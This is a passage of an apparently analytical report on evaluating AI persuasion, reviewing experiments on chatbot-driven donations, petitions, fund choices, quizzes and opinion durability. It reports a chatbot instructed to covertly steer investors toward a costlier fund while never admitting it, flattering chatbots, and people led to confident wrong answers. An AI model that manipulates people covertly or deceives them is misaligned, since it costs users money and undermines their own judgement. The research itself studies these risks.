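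In this example, the conversation has made both Ruth and her neighbour care more. The questionnaire shows the change only in Ruth and the petition only in her neighbour, so attitudes and actions seem to move separately even though the same process drives both. The researchers checked whether supporters had no room left at the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain their result. But the neighbour had room to move from 6 to 7, and he stayed at 6 because a change worth 4p was too small to move him a whole point.

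He would also sign if the petition were still worth 8p to him and he would pay 4p to avoid going back on something he had told the chatbot. The acts that the chatbot was not instructed to request are more useful for telling these cases apart. Participants gave slightly more money and kept more of it with the sponsor, so some of them may well have come to care more about the cause or to expect more from the organisation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, studies fundraising, where the request is for the costly act itself.

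Clicking should have been an attractive way for the neighbour to show a stronger wish, since 100 clicks would have sent £3 to the organisation at no cost to him. Unless most people were already clicking almost as often as they could, an average increase of 2.3 clicks suggests that few participants wanted the cause to succeed much more than before. Mobilisation and compliance more likely explain most of the extra signatures.

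## Losing money by following a chatbot: the dominated fund experiment

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) of the University of Bayreuth tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to choose the more expensive of two funds that track the same index and differ only in their fees. It often could. Someone who gives part of a bonus to a woodland charity may really want more woodland, but nobody has a comparable reason to choose the fund with higher fees, so the result shows that people can pay for something without having come to want it.

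### Two funds and one index

The 2,300 people who acted as investors each set up a six-period savings plan with 100 units of experimental currency per period, each worth a quarter of a penny. Participants first chose how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 units to all 100, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. After choosing the amount, participants saw the fees of two providers for the first time and chose one for the whole plan.

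Provider A charged 2 units per period and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per period and 3% of the final value. At the end, a participant's fund was worth

(x − β) × (1 − α) × S

where x is the amount invested per period, β is the fixed fee, α is the percentage fee and S is the combined growth of the six payments. S depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers and cannot affect which one is better. Provider A pays more when

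0.91 × (x − 2) > 0.97 × (x − 6)

which holds if x is 66 or less. From 67 upwards, provider B pays more. In the table below, the last column uses the average value of S, which is about 11.1.

| Invested per period | After A's fees | After B's fees | Better provider | Average cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.4 | 13.6 | A | 7.8p |
| 50 | 43.7 | 42.7 | A | 2.8p |
| 66 | 58.24 | 58.20 | A | 0.1p |
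| 80 | 71.0 | 71.8 | B | 2.2p |
| 100 | 89.2 | 91.2 | B | 5.6p |

One provider was therefore better in every possible market, for both cautious and adventurous investors. Economists call the other option "dominated". But choosing it cost at most about 9p on average, while participants earned an average of £4.46 in total, including a fixed £2.50.

### Advice from chatbots and from people

Three hundred investors chose without advice. Another 600 first talked with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed it to steer investors subtly towards one provider, picked at random, and never to admit it, but gave it no arguments for either provider. When the researchers simply asked the model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so it could have given good advice.

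Another 600 investors used the same chatbot but believed their bank had provided it. A participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not its size or which choice triggered it. In the remaining groups, the adviser was a human participant who could earn the same £2.50. Six hundred investors had a lay adviser, and 200 had someone who reported working as a financial adviser.

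| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 29 points when it promoted the worse one.

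Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The disclosure was rather weak, because investors learned that someone stood to gain but not which fund to suspect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read which position the chatbot would argue for changed their views half as much as people who didn't.

The chatbots also steered people more effectively than the paid lay advisers. The researchers ran the treatments on different days instead of assigning people to them at random, so all comparisons between the groups, including those with people who had no advice, need some caution. The groups differed in occupation and region of origin, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results. The professionals came close to the chatbots when promoting the worse fund, and there were so few professionals that the remaining gap could be due to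 chance.

The transcripts give some idea of how the chatbots succeeded. They didn't need long conversations, since investors most often sent a single message and the chatbots' instructions limited each reply to three short sentences. Chatbots used fees as an argument in 91% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 81%. GPT-5 mini rated each transcript's persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, giving the chatbots an average of 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7. Accounting for this score reduced the gap in their success rates from 12 percentage points to 2, or to 6 when the analysis also included measures of writing style.

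GPT-5 mini may be biased toward its own way of arguing, although a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced similar results. Investors also knew whether their adviser was an AI, which may explain some of the chatbots' advantage.

### A price that people did not know they were paying

Suppose Ruth invests all 100 units and the chatbot promotes provider A. Let g be how much more she expects to receive from A than from B, and d what going along with the chatbot is worth to her. She chooses A if

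g + d > 0

The true value of g is about −6p. If Ruth knows this, she chooses A only if she would give up more than 6p to please the chatbot. If the chatbot has convinced her that A will pay 10p more, she chooses A even if she doesn't care about pleasing it. In both cases, she values money as much as she did before.

This also shows that the earlier model, v + d > c, assumes people know the cost, because a cost they don't know about can't filter out half-hearted choices. A donor knows they are giving up 40p, but an investor who picks the wrong fund gives up money and may still believe they have made a profit. Something similar can happen in the finance task in Google DeepMind's study, where a new belief about a fund was enough to make staking a bonus attractive.

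The choices without advice suggest that few people understood the fees. Among investors for whom B was better, 88% chose it, but so did 72% of those for whom A was better. Most people probably just looked for the lower percentage, and whether they were right depended on how much they happened to have invested. When a chatbot promoted A to people who should have chosen B, only 48% still chose B. The chatbot led many people away from the better fund, but they may not have understood why B was better.

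Mistaken beliefs seem the most likely explanation for the losses, since the chatbots mostly argued about fees and the funds differed only in their fees. Kindness to the other participant explains little, because the neutral chatbot was about as effective as the bank's, even though only following the bank's could benefit somebody else. But a 6p loss is too small to rule out that some people followed the advice because they felt awkward ignoring it after requesting it. Greubel and colleagues asked investors at the end how confident they were of having picked the better fund. They did not ask what investors thought each provider would charge them, or let anyone choose again with the right figures.

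### When people are paid to be right

A quiz is a simpler version of the same situation, because a participant who wants the reward has no reason to prefer a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or with a person who earned money for persuading them. This partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random.

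People working alone answered 70% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a person did. It rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78% when a person did. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75% to 58% when it argued for wrong answers. Both models are now old, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

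Participants followed Claude less as the quiz continued, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After a participant had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer that Claude had argued against, compliance with its advice fell from 73% to 60%. Compliance with human persuaders showed no such drop. Participants seem to have been judging Claude as a source of information and trusting it less after they noticed an error, which politeness alone would not explain. However, the analysis was exploratory, and people who spot one error may be harder to persuade in general.

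Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a different kind of deference in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

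The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions, first without these stakes and then with them.

| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
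| Study 2 | on request | 17 → 21 | 1 → 2 | 28 → 33 | 10 → 17 |
| Study 3 | on request | 32 → 41 | 2 → 8 | 28 → 27 | 11 → 16 |
| Study 4 | automatic | 35 → 39 | 1 → 7 | 27 → 27 | 7 → 14 |

The stakes helped a little. People asked the AI less often, overrode it more often and gave more right answers. But even with money at risk, they declined far fewer questions than people without AI did.

Under these rules, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, participants with stakes and AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without AI, so answering looked worthwhile to most of those with AI. The payment rule implies that they lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 8 cents. The stake was only ten cents a question, and larger sums might have made people check more carefully.

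*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* covers tasks with right answers, such as working out a tax bill, and tasks without them, such as sharing money with a stranger. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions. They first said which way they leaned, then made some decisions alone, some after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking with a more flattering version.

Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the way people already leaned. Even so, it moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts in an accompanying survey had predicted that it would move them further apart. The more flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap between the two groups.

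The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors on the tasks with right answers by 0.12 standard deviations, so people had learned something. Choices in the subjective tasks converged by a similar amount, which suggests people may have been learning there too. For example, someone who gives a stranger more after a chat may only have noticed that the researchers would double the gift. The similarity doesn't prove this, because a change of taste could produce a shift of similar size.

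Participants also reported how certain they were that their choice was the best one, "given your preferences". Influence evaluations could usefully include a similar question, because it separates uncertainty about what to do from what a person wants. But certainty doesn't show what people believe. The flattering chatbot increased certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced errors less, and in the film experiment people became much more confident as their answers got worse. An evaluator needs to ask Ruth what she thinks each fund will pay as well as how sure she is.

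### Correcting the belief and offering the choice again

If a false belief may lie behind a costly choice, a researcher can correct the belief and see whether the person still makes the same choice. For a conversation about a charity, the test could work like this:

1. Make the same costly offer to people who have talked with the chatbot and to a comparison group who have not.
2. Ask everyone what they believe about the options, with a small reward for accuracy.
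3. Give everyone the same correct figures.
4. Make the offer again, and let a random draw decide whether the first or second answer counts.

The draw makes both answers incentive-compatible.

Suppose the chatbot has told people that 40p restores 35 square metres of peat bog, when the true figure is 5. Before the correction, people who talked with the chatbot will pay 45p on average and the comparison group 12p, as in the earlier example. After everyone has seen the true figure, the averages fall to 22p and 10p. The difference between the groups has fallen from 33p to 12p, so false beliefs about the area probably accounted for 21p of it. Everyone now expects 5 square metres, so the chatbot group values each one at 4.4p and the comparison group at 2p. The remaining 12p difference is more likely to reflect a change in preferences than the original 33p was.

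The comparison group needs the figures too, because a chatbot can also change choices by telling people something true. If the researcher corrected only the chatbot's errors, the comparison group would still lack the true information, and the researcher could mistake its effect for a change in what people want.

Economists have used parts of this test to study mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke rules they had endorsed could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rules. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, measured people's demand for lightbulbs before and after giving them information about energy costs. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL,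 many participants still preferred incandescent bulbs after receiving the information. These participants evidently had some reason for their preference other than not knowing the running costs.

The dominated funds would be a good check on the test, because no change in taste could justify choosing the worse one. Suppose that after seeing the correct payouts, 12% of people whose chatbot had promoted the worse fund still chose it, compared with 5% of people who had no advice. The extra 7 percentage points would have to come from confusion, distrust of the researcher, deference or reluctance to admit a mistake. If a similar gap remained in an experiment about peat bogs after people were given the correct facts, it would be weak evidence that they had come to care more about bogs.

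### What a correction can change

Correcting what a chatbot said also influences people, and can change their beliefs more than the conversation did. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and a correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. If Ruth learns that the chatbot misled her about the bog, she may lose interest in the charity altogether, and a real increase in how much she cares would then disappear from the results. Presenting the figures without blaming the chatbot reduces this risk, but some people may then still believe the chatbot. The researcher should ask about beliefs again before repeating the offer, to check that the correction worked.

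*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises a similar concern about earlier experiments on mistakes, whose two main approaches both involve some "education" or "preaching". A participant who receives new figures and a second chance may reasonably conclude that the researcher thinks the first answer was wrong. Others may keep their first answer because changing it would look foolish. Giving some people the second offer without any correction would show how much answers change just because people are asked again, but not how many people privately changed their minds and kept the old answer to save face.

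Asking people about their beliefs may also change what they choose. In Study 2 of the film experiments, participants rated their confidence after every question, and those with neither AI nor stakes declined only 17% of the questions. In the other four experiments, comparable participants declined 32% to 44%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing, and removed it from the next experiment. A researcher can check for this by asking only a random half of participants what they believe before they choose.

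The hardest cases are conversations about questions a fact sheet can't settle. Researchers can calculate what a fund will pay, and perhaps how much bog a donation restores, but not whether a campaign will succeed or a politician is sincere. Even when the facts are clear, they may not cover everything a person has come to believe, including how far to trust the chatbot. A page of figures can also distract Ruth from the rare birds she had begun to care about. If her offer then drops, she may have corrected a mistake or just stopped thinking about the birds.

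## Asking again weeks or months later, with and without money

When no fact sheet can settle what someone believes, a researcher can wait and make the same offer again. By then the chatbot is gone and nobody has just asked for anything, so the wish to please the chatbot should have little influence. Kelman's last questionnaire worked on the same principle. Follow-ups to AI persuasion experiments usually only ask people for their opinions again, but one team also gave people a second chance to donate.

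### Claude against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, either an AI model or a person tried to change the participant's view on one of ten British policy questions, and the researchers did not tell the participant which it was. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, with cash prizes for the best.

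In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral topic did. That was 6 points more than the championship debaters moved them, and the canvassers in the third experiment trailed the AI by about as much. The team then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. This narrowed the gap to 4 points. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the team limited it to messages of about 55 words, sent after a 90-second delay.

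The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up. Many participants probably came away with new beliefs, some of which were false.

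The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked for about ten minutes about the charity Save the Children, either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK. The choice of charity favoured the canvassers, because their firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

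| Comparison | Extra donated, on average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (1,528 people) against neutral chat (341) | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers (1,019) against neutral chat (341) | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Claude against canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

Claude was more than three times as effective as the canvassers (21.3 ÷ 6.6 = 3.2). The canvassers' effect may have been as small as 1.5p, so this ratio is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 2 to more than 11. But Claude almost certainly raised more. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 13p higher.

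The researchers had instructed Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, so people may have given more because of what they now believed about the charity. Some may also have given more because they were asked. In the earlier experiments on demand effects, simply asking people for a favour raised the amount they gave out of a dollar by 15 cents. But the canvassers also asked for money and raised only 6.6p, so being asked cannot explain most of Claude's result.

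Claude may still have made refusing more awkward. In a questionnaire, participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques. The gaps were widest for helping people plan how to act (15 points out of 100) and drawing out small commitments (13 points), although Claude's instructions covered only the impact of donations, where the gap was 10 points. The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything highly.

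### A second £1

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the team invited these participants back, gave them a new £1 and asked how much of it they wanted to donate to Save the Children. The effects of Claude and the canvassers were no longer detectable. People who had talked with Claude gave 1.4p more than people who had talked with a canvasser, with a 95% interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more.

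Most of Claude's lead over the canvassers had therefore disappeared, since even 5p is only a third of the original 14.7p. It is less clear that Claude's whole effect had disappeared. The comparison group started with only 341 people, so the original estimate of 21.3p had a margin of error of nearly 5p either way. If the second estimate was about as precise, a remaining effect of 3p or 4p could easily have gone undetected.

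The team also asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, typically ten months later. The 2,782 who answered were at most about 69% of the original participants. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant.

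A little of the change in opinion lasted ten months, while the change in donations had apparently disappeared in less than five. This is what we would expect if people had given mainly to please, so the donations may seem to show something the questionnaires had missed.

The figures do not support this conclusion, because the AI's effects on opinions and donations may have faded at the same rate. About 14% of the effect on opinions remained. If the same share of the effect on donations had remained, people would still have been giving 3p more than the comparison group (0.14 × 21.3p). With the precision of the original experiment, the researchers would have had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 3p difference, and they would have needed roughly five times as many participants to have an 80% chance.

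The two follow-ups also differed in their topics, the AI's instructions and the delay. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no clear link between the two kinds of effect even on the day of the conversation, so there is little reason to expect them to be correlated.

### The retention ratio

Comparisons like these are easier with a common measure. The retention ratio is the treatment effect at the delayed check divided by the effect measured straight after the conversation:

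retention ratio = later effect ÷ immediate effect

Each effect is a difference from a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means the effect has not faded, and a ratio of 0 means none of it is left.

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) report one of the highest ratios. Intellectual humility means recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong, and psychologists generally regard it as a stable trait. Two hundred Americans spent about 12 minutes with a chatbot that explained the idea, asked them to apply it and then asked them to come up with their own examples. Another 200 chatted with an AI about unrelated matters, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone rated themselves on six statements using a seven-point scale before the conversation, right after it and 14 days later.

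Right after the conversation, the first group's score had risen by 0.26 points and the comparison group's by 0.073, an effect of 0.187 points. Two weeks later the effect was again 0.187. The ratio of these two figures is 1.00, but Mahjabin and Baten report 1.02.

A ratio based on two uncertain numbers is itself uncertain. According to their model, the change in the effect between the two checks could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 0.091 points to a rise of 0.092. If the immediate effect was exactly 0.187, the limits of the ratio are

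(0.187 − 0.091) ÷ 0.187 = 0.51
(0.187 + 0.092) ÷ 0.187 = 1.49

The immediate effect is also an estimate, and allowing for its error gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.7. Mahjabin and Baten are right that they detected no decay, but they could have missed a two-fifths drop in the effect over two weeks.

The ratio becomes nearly useless when the immediate effect is small or uncertain. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6p at first, but the lower end of the interval was 1.5p. If a later check had found an effect of 1.5p, that could have been all of the original effect or less than a quarter of it. A high ratio also doesn't mean a large effect. The full effect of the humility conversation lasted, but it was less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

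The immediate and later effects should be measured in the same people. Suppose a chatbot permanently raises donations by 40p for half of its participants and by nothing for the rest, an average of 20p. If everyone in the unaffected half returns for the second check but only half of the others do, the average effect drops to about 13p, even though the effect on each person is the same as before. Dividing 13p by the original 20p gives a ratio of about 0.67. But the immediate effect among the people who returned was also 13p, so the correct ratio is 1.

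### Follow-ups without money

In their earlier experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Among those who answered both times, 36% of the effect remained after one set of conversations and 42% after another.

This and the later result together suggest that changes in opinion do not fade at a constant rate. If about 40% of a change survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the later experiments found 14%. Perhaps one part of the change disappears within weeks and a smaller part lasts much longer. The inference is rough because the two projects used different models and participants, though both measured British adults' opinions on 100-point scales.

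Warmth towards political opponents faded much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 1,104 Democrats talk with a chatbot for five minutes. For about half of them, the chatbot played a typical Republican, and for the rest it debated cats and dogs. Straight afterwards, the first group rated Republicans 9.75 points warmer on a 100-point scale than the second group did. A week later, 84% of the participants rated Republicans again, and the difference was 1.03 points, with an interval from −0.41 to 2.47.

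Many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, so the average doesn't show the full result. When the researchers compared people's ranks instead of their scores, about 21% of the effect remained, which was statistically significant.

In a separate experiment, the same team asked 1,069 Democrats and Republicans to choose between two uncomfortable tasks. They had to spend three minutes either talking with a real member of the other party or reflecting on their own death. After talking about immigration with a chatbot that played an opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% after the chat about pets. The researchers offered this choice only on the day of the chat, so nobody knows whether people would still have chosen the conversation once most of the warmth had faded.

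Changes in moral judgements seem to have lasted better. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants came back.

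Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. After subtracting that decline, the effect is 0.47 points both times, a retention ratio of about 1, although the researchers describe it as growing stronger. Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, ratings were 1.25 points above the starting level straight after the conversation and 1.48 points above it two weeks later, but these figures come from only 26 people.

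Another reason for caution is that the ratings might have changed without the chatbot. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever happens in between, and this chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they tend to drift anyway. The researchers say that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

They also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The conversations shifted these answers slightly at first, but two weeks later there was no overall effect, although people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did recommend more punishment than they had at the start. If participants had come to see the acts differently, one might expect their views on punishment to change more consistently. But the chatbot's instructions covered only how immoral the acts were, and people can think an act is worse without wanting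 a harsher penalty.

These are the retention ratios. The ones for donations and warmth are rougher than the others because their immediate effects are based on data that includes people who did not return for the follow-up.

| What the researchers measured | Delay | Retention ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations: Claude's lead over the canvassers | 4.5 months | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
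| Opinions on British policy, several AI models | 10 months | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Opinions on British policy, human persuaders | 10 months | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.26 |
| Opinions on British policy, GPT-4o | 1 month | 0.36 and 0.42 | both clearly above 0 |
| Warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 1.02 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Moral judgements, towards leniency | 2 weeks | about 1.0 | wide, with 47 people |

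Delay alone cannot explain the pattern, since warmth faded more in a week than changes in opinion did in a month. The conversation's topic, its length and what participants had to do may all matter. The humility chatbot had people explain the idea in their own words and invent examples, whereas the Democrats only had to find out what a Republican thought.

### What can last besides a new want

According to the paper on the donation experiment, effects that persist for months are hard to reconcile with people "saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear". This is convincing for the 1.9 points that persisted, since few people would stay polite for ten months to a stranger they had met once, by text. But a lasting effect that isn't due to politeness may still not be a change in preference.

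Some people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. In the moral judgement experiment, participants rated the same acts three times in about two weeks. Someone who recalls choosing 7 after the conversation can choose 7 again without reconsidering the act. People in the comparison condition do this too, so the difference between the two conditions remains even when the conversation no longer affects what people think. People are less likely to remember their answers after a longer delay or on a finer scale, and after ten months hardly anyone will remember marking 63 out of 100.

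Others may remember only which side they took and want to stick to it. If Ruth gave 60p to the bog charity in May and the same researchers offer her the same choice in October, she may give again because refusing would make her first gift look insincere. A delay weakens this wish to be consistent only if she forgets her first choice or stops caring about it.

Disguising the second survey is a partial remedy. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had 811 Americans talk with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about support for Ukraine. One version was told to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and the other to leave their opinions alone. The persuasive version brought people 0.39 points closer to the middle. About a month later, Walter invited them to what looked like an unrelated study, with another researcher's name, a new layout and colour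 scheme, and extra questions on other subjects. Seventy per cent took part, and the effect was still statistically significant.

People who did not connect the two surveys had no reason to please the first researcher or to match what they had told him. Walter asked the same question about Ukraine both times, so they could still have wanted to feel consistent. Even so, his result is better evidence against compliance than an ordinary follow-up with the same retention would be.

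In Walter's data, opinion change was associated with learning new information and trusting its source. This suggests that people's beliefs changed, but does not show that they had come to want something different. In a second experiment, on immigration, participants could give part of a dollar to someone who had started on the opposite side of the issue. Neither the chatbot nor a human persuader nor a written text significantly changed the amount they gave. That decision measured generosity towards opponents more than views on immigration, and Walter did not repeat it later.

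Beliefs can last. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalised conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. Ruth may likewise keep giving to the bog charity for years because she believes a false figure, and repeating the offer would not reveal that.

The humility result raises a similar question, since Mahjabin and Baten describe humility as a matter of beliefs about one's own knowledge. The chatbot taught people that humility means knowing the limits of their knowledge, being open to opposing views and being willing to revise their beliefs. People then answered a questionnaire about whether they accept that their beliefs may be wrong and whether they reconsider their opinions in light of new evidence. After spending 12 minutes learning what a humble person does,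 they could still have remembered the lesson two weeks later and given humbler answers without becoming any humbler.

Mahjabin and Baten reply that scores on such questionnaires correlate with behaviour, such as seeking out information, and do not depend too much on a wish to look good. They say they did not use a behavioural test because people can behave the same way for different reasons. Someone who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and someone who looks up more information may be humble, curious or anxious. Donations are ambiguous in the same way, and repeating them after a delay does not remove the ambiguity.

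### Why an effect can fade

If people gave to Save the Children only because Claude made it hard to refuse, their second donations should be about the same as everyone else's. Months later, the wish to please Claude had probably gone and the wish to be consistent had weakened. The wish to please the researchers, which de Quidt and colleagues consider a minor problem in well-designed studies, may not have mattered much either time. Compliance would therefore lead to a fall from 21p to roughly nothing, but the same fall could happen if people came to value the donation less.

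One explanation is that people forget. Ruth may have sincerely wanted to give after hearing what 40p could do, then forgotten it all by October. In that case, her decision on the day was not a favour to anyone. This explanation fits an AI that persuades with dozens of facts, since most people will remember only a few.

People also hear other arguments before they are asked again. Lira Luttges and colleagues expected the effect to fade considerably, because people form their attitudes towards the other party over years and probably reinforce them every day through the media they follow. A Democrat who liked Republicans better on Monday but disliked them again a week later may still have felt real warmth for part of that week.

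The researchers found no sign that the AI's effect on opinions faded faster than that of human persuaders. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, but the intervals overlap so much that the two could have faded at the same rate, or either could have faded faster. One might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster because, according to an older theory in psychology, attitudes fade faster when people have not thought carefully about the arguments, and the AI's long, rapid messages gave participants little time to think of objections.

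The retention ratio can fall even if nobody in the chatbot group has lost interest, because the comparison group may have changed. For example, if a charity runs a television campaign between the two checks, people who chatted about something neutral may learn the same facts from the advertisements, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

People asked to donate again may give less because they feel they have already given. Suppose the conversation with Claude left people wanting to donate 10p more, even months later, but every extra penny they gave the first time made them give 0.4p less the second time. They gave 21p more in the first round, so they would hold back about 8.4p in the second, and the researchers would see an effect of only 1.6p even though the preference had lasted. Stating an opinion doesn't make people hold back when asked again, so donations could fade faster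 than opinions even if the underlying changes lasted equally long.

This effect may well have been slight, since the gift was less than a pound and the gap was several months, and a wish to be consistent would have worked against it. A researcher could measure both influences by letting only a random half of the participants donate on the first day and making everyone the same offer later.

Dropout can make an effect look more or less durable than it was. People who resented the chatbot may ignore the second invitation, which would exaggerate the lasting effect, while losing the people it moved most would hide some of it. In the experiments on policy opinions, people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked with a human, and the AI's effect was still larger after several corrections for dropout. Equal return rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people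 could still have dropped out of each group.

Finally, the timing of a follow-up limits what we can learn from it. A wish to please the chatbot should weaken within hours of the conversation, once there is nobody left to disappoint, while forgetting and counter-arguments usually take longer to weaken an effect. An effect that halves by the next morning is therefore more likely to reflect compliance or a passing shift of attention than one that halves over a month. None of these teams checked more than once after the day of the conversation. Claude's effect on donations may have disappeared overnight or faded over the summer, and a single measurement after four and a half months would give the same result either way.

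## How to build these measures into an influence evaluation

None of the experiments described so far combined paid choices with questions about beliefs, a way to limit participants' wish to please, and a repeated offer. A single test could include all four, and some AI developers already run experiments with people that they could extend.

### What developers and regulators do now

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models (Google DeepMind, 2025). It defined a critical capability level for manipulation, the level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially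 change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first release to outsiders, and reassesses a later version if it has gained enough ability to undermine the original judgement. Staff may check for such gains with lighter tests, including automated benchmarks. The company also sets alert thresholds, which can draw on test results, expert assessments or other information, and which should give warning before a model reaches the critical level. The April version added lower "tracked" levels for some risks but not for manipulation, so a model that nudged millions of small decisions without causing severe harm might not reach any level.

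In March 2026, King still called the manipulation level exploratory. By October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had about 14 pages on manipulation, including 11 on the capability assessment and a section on testing by outsiders. The equivalent assessment for cyber attacks is about two pages long.

The UK AI Security Institute has done more work with real money. Its staff helped run both the petition experiments and the comparison of Claude with professional fundraisers, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first published in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In April 2025, OpenAI took persuasion off the list of severe risks it tracks and chose to handle it mainly through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them.

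Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that Claude had played a role in their decision. Some of those who didn't acknowledge it may have been right, since they might have made the same choice without the advice. Asking people whether a chatbot influenced them therefore can't replace a comparison group.

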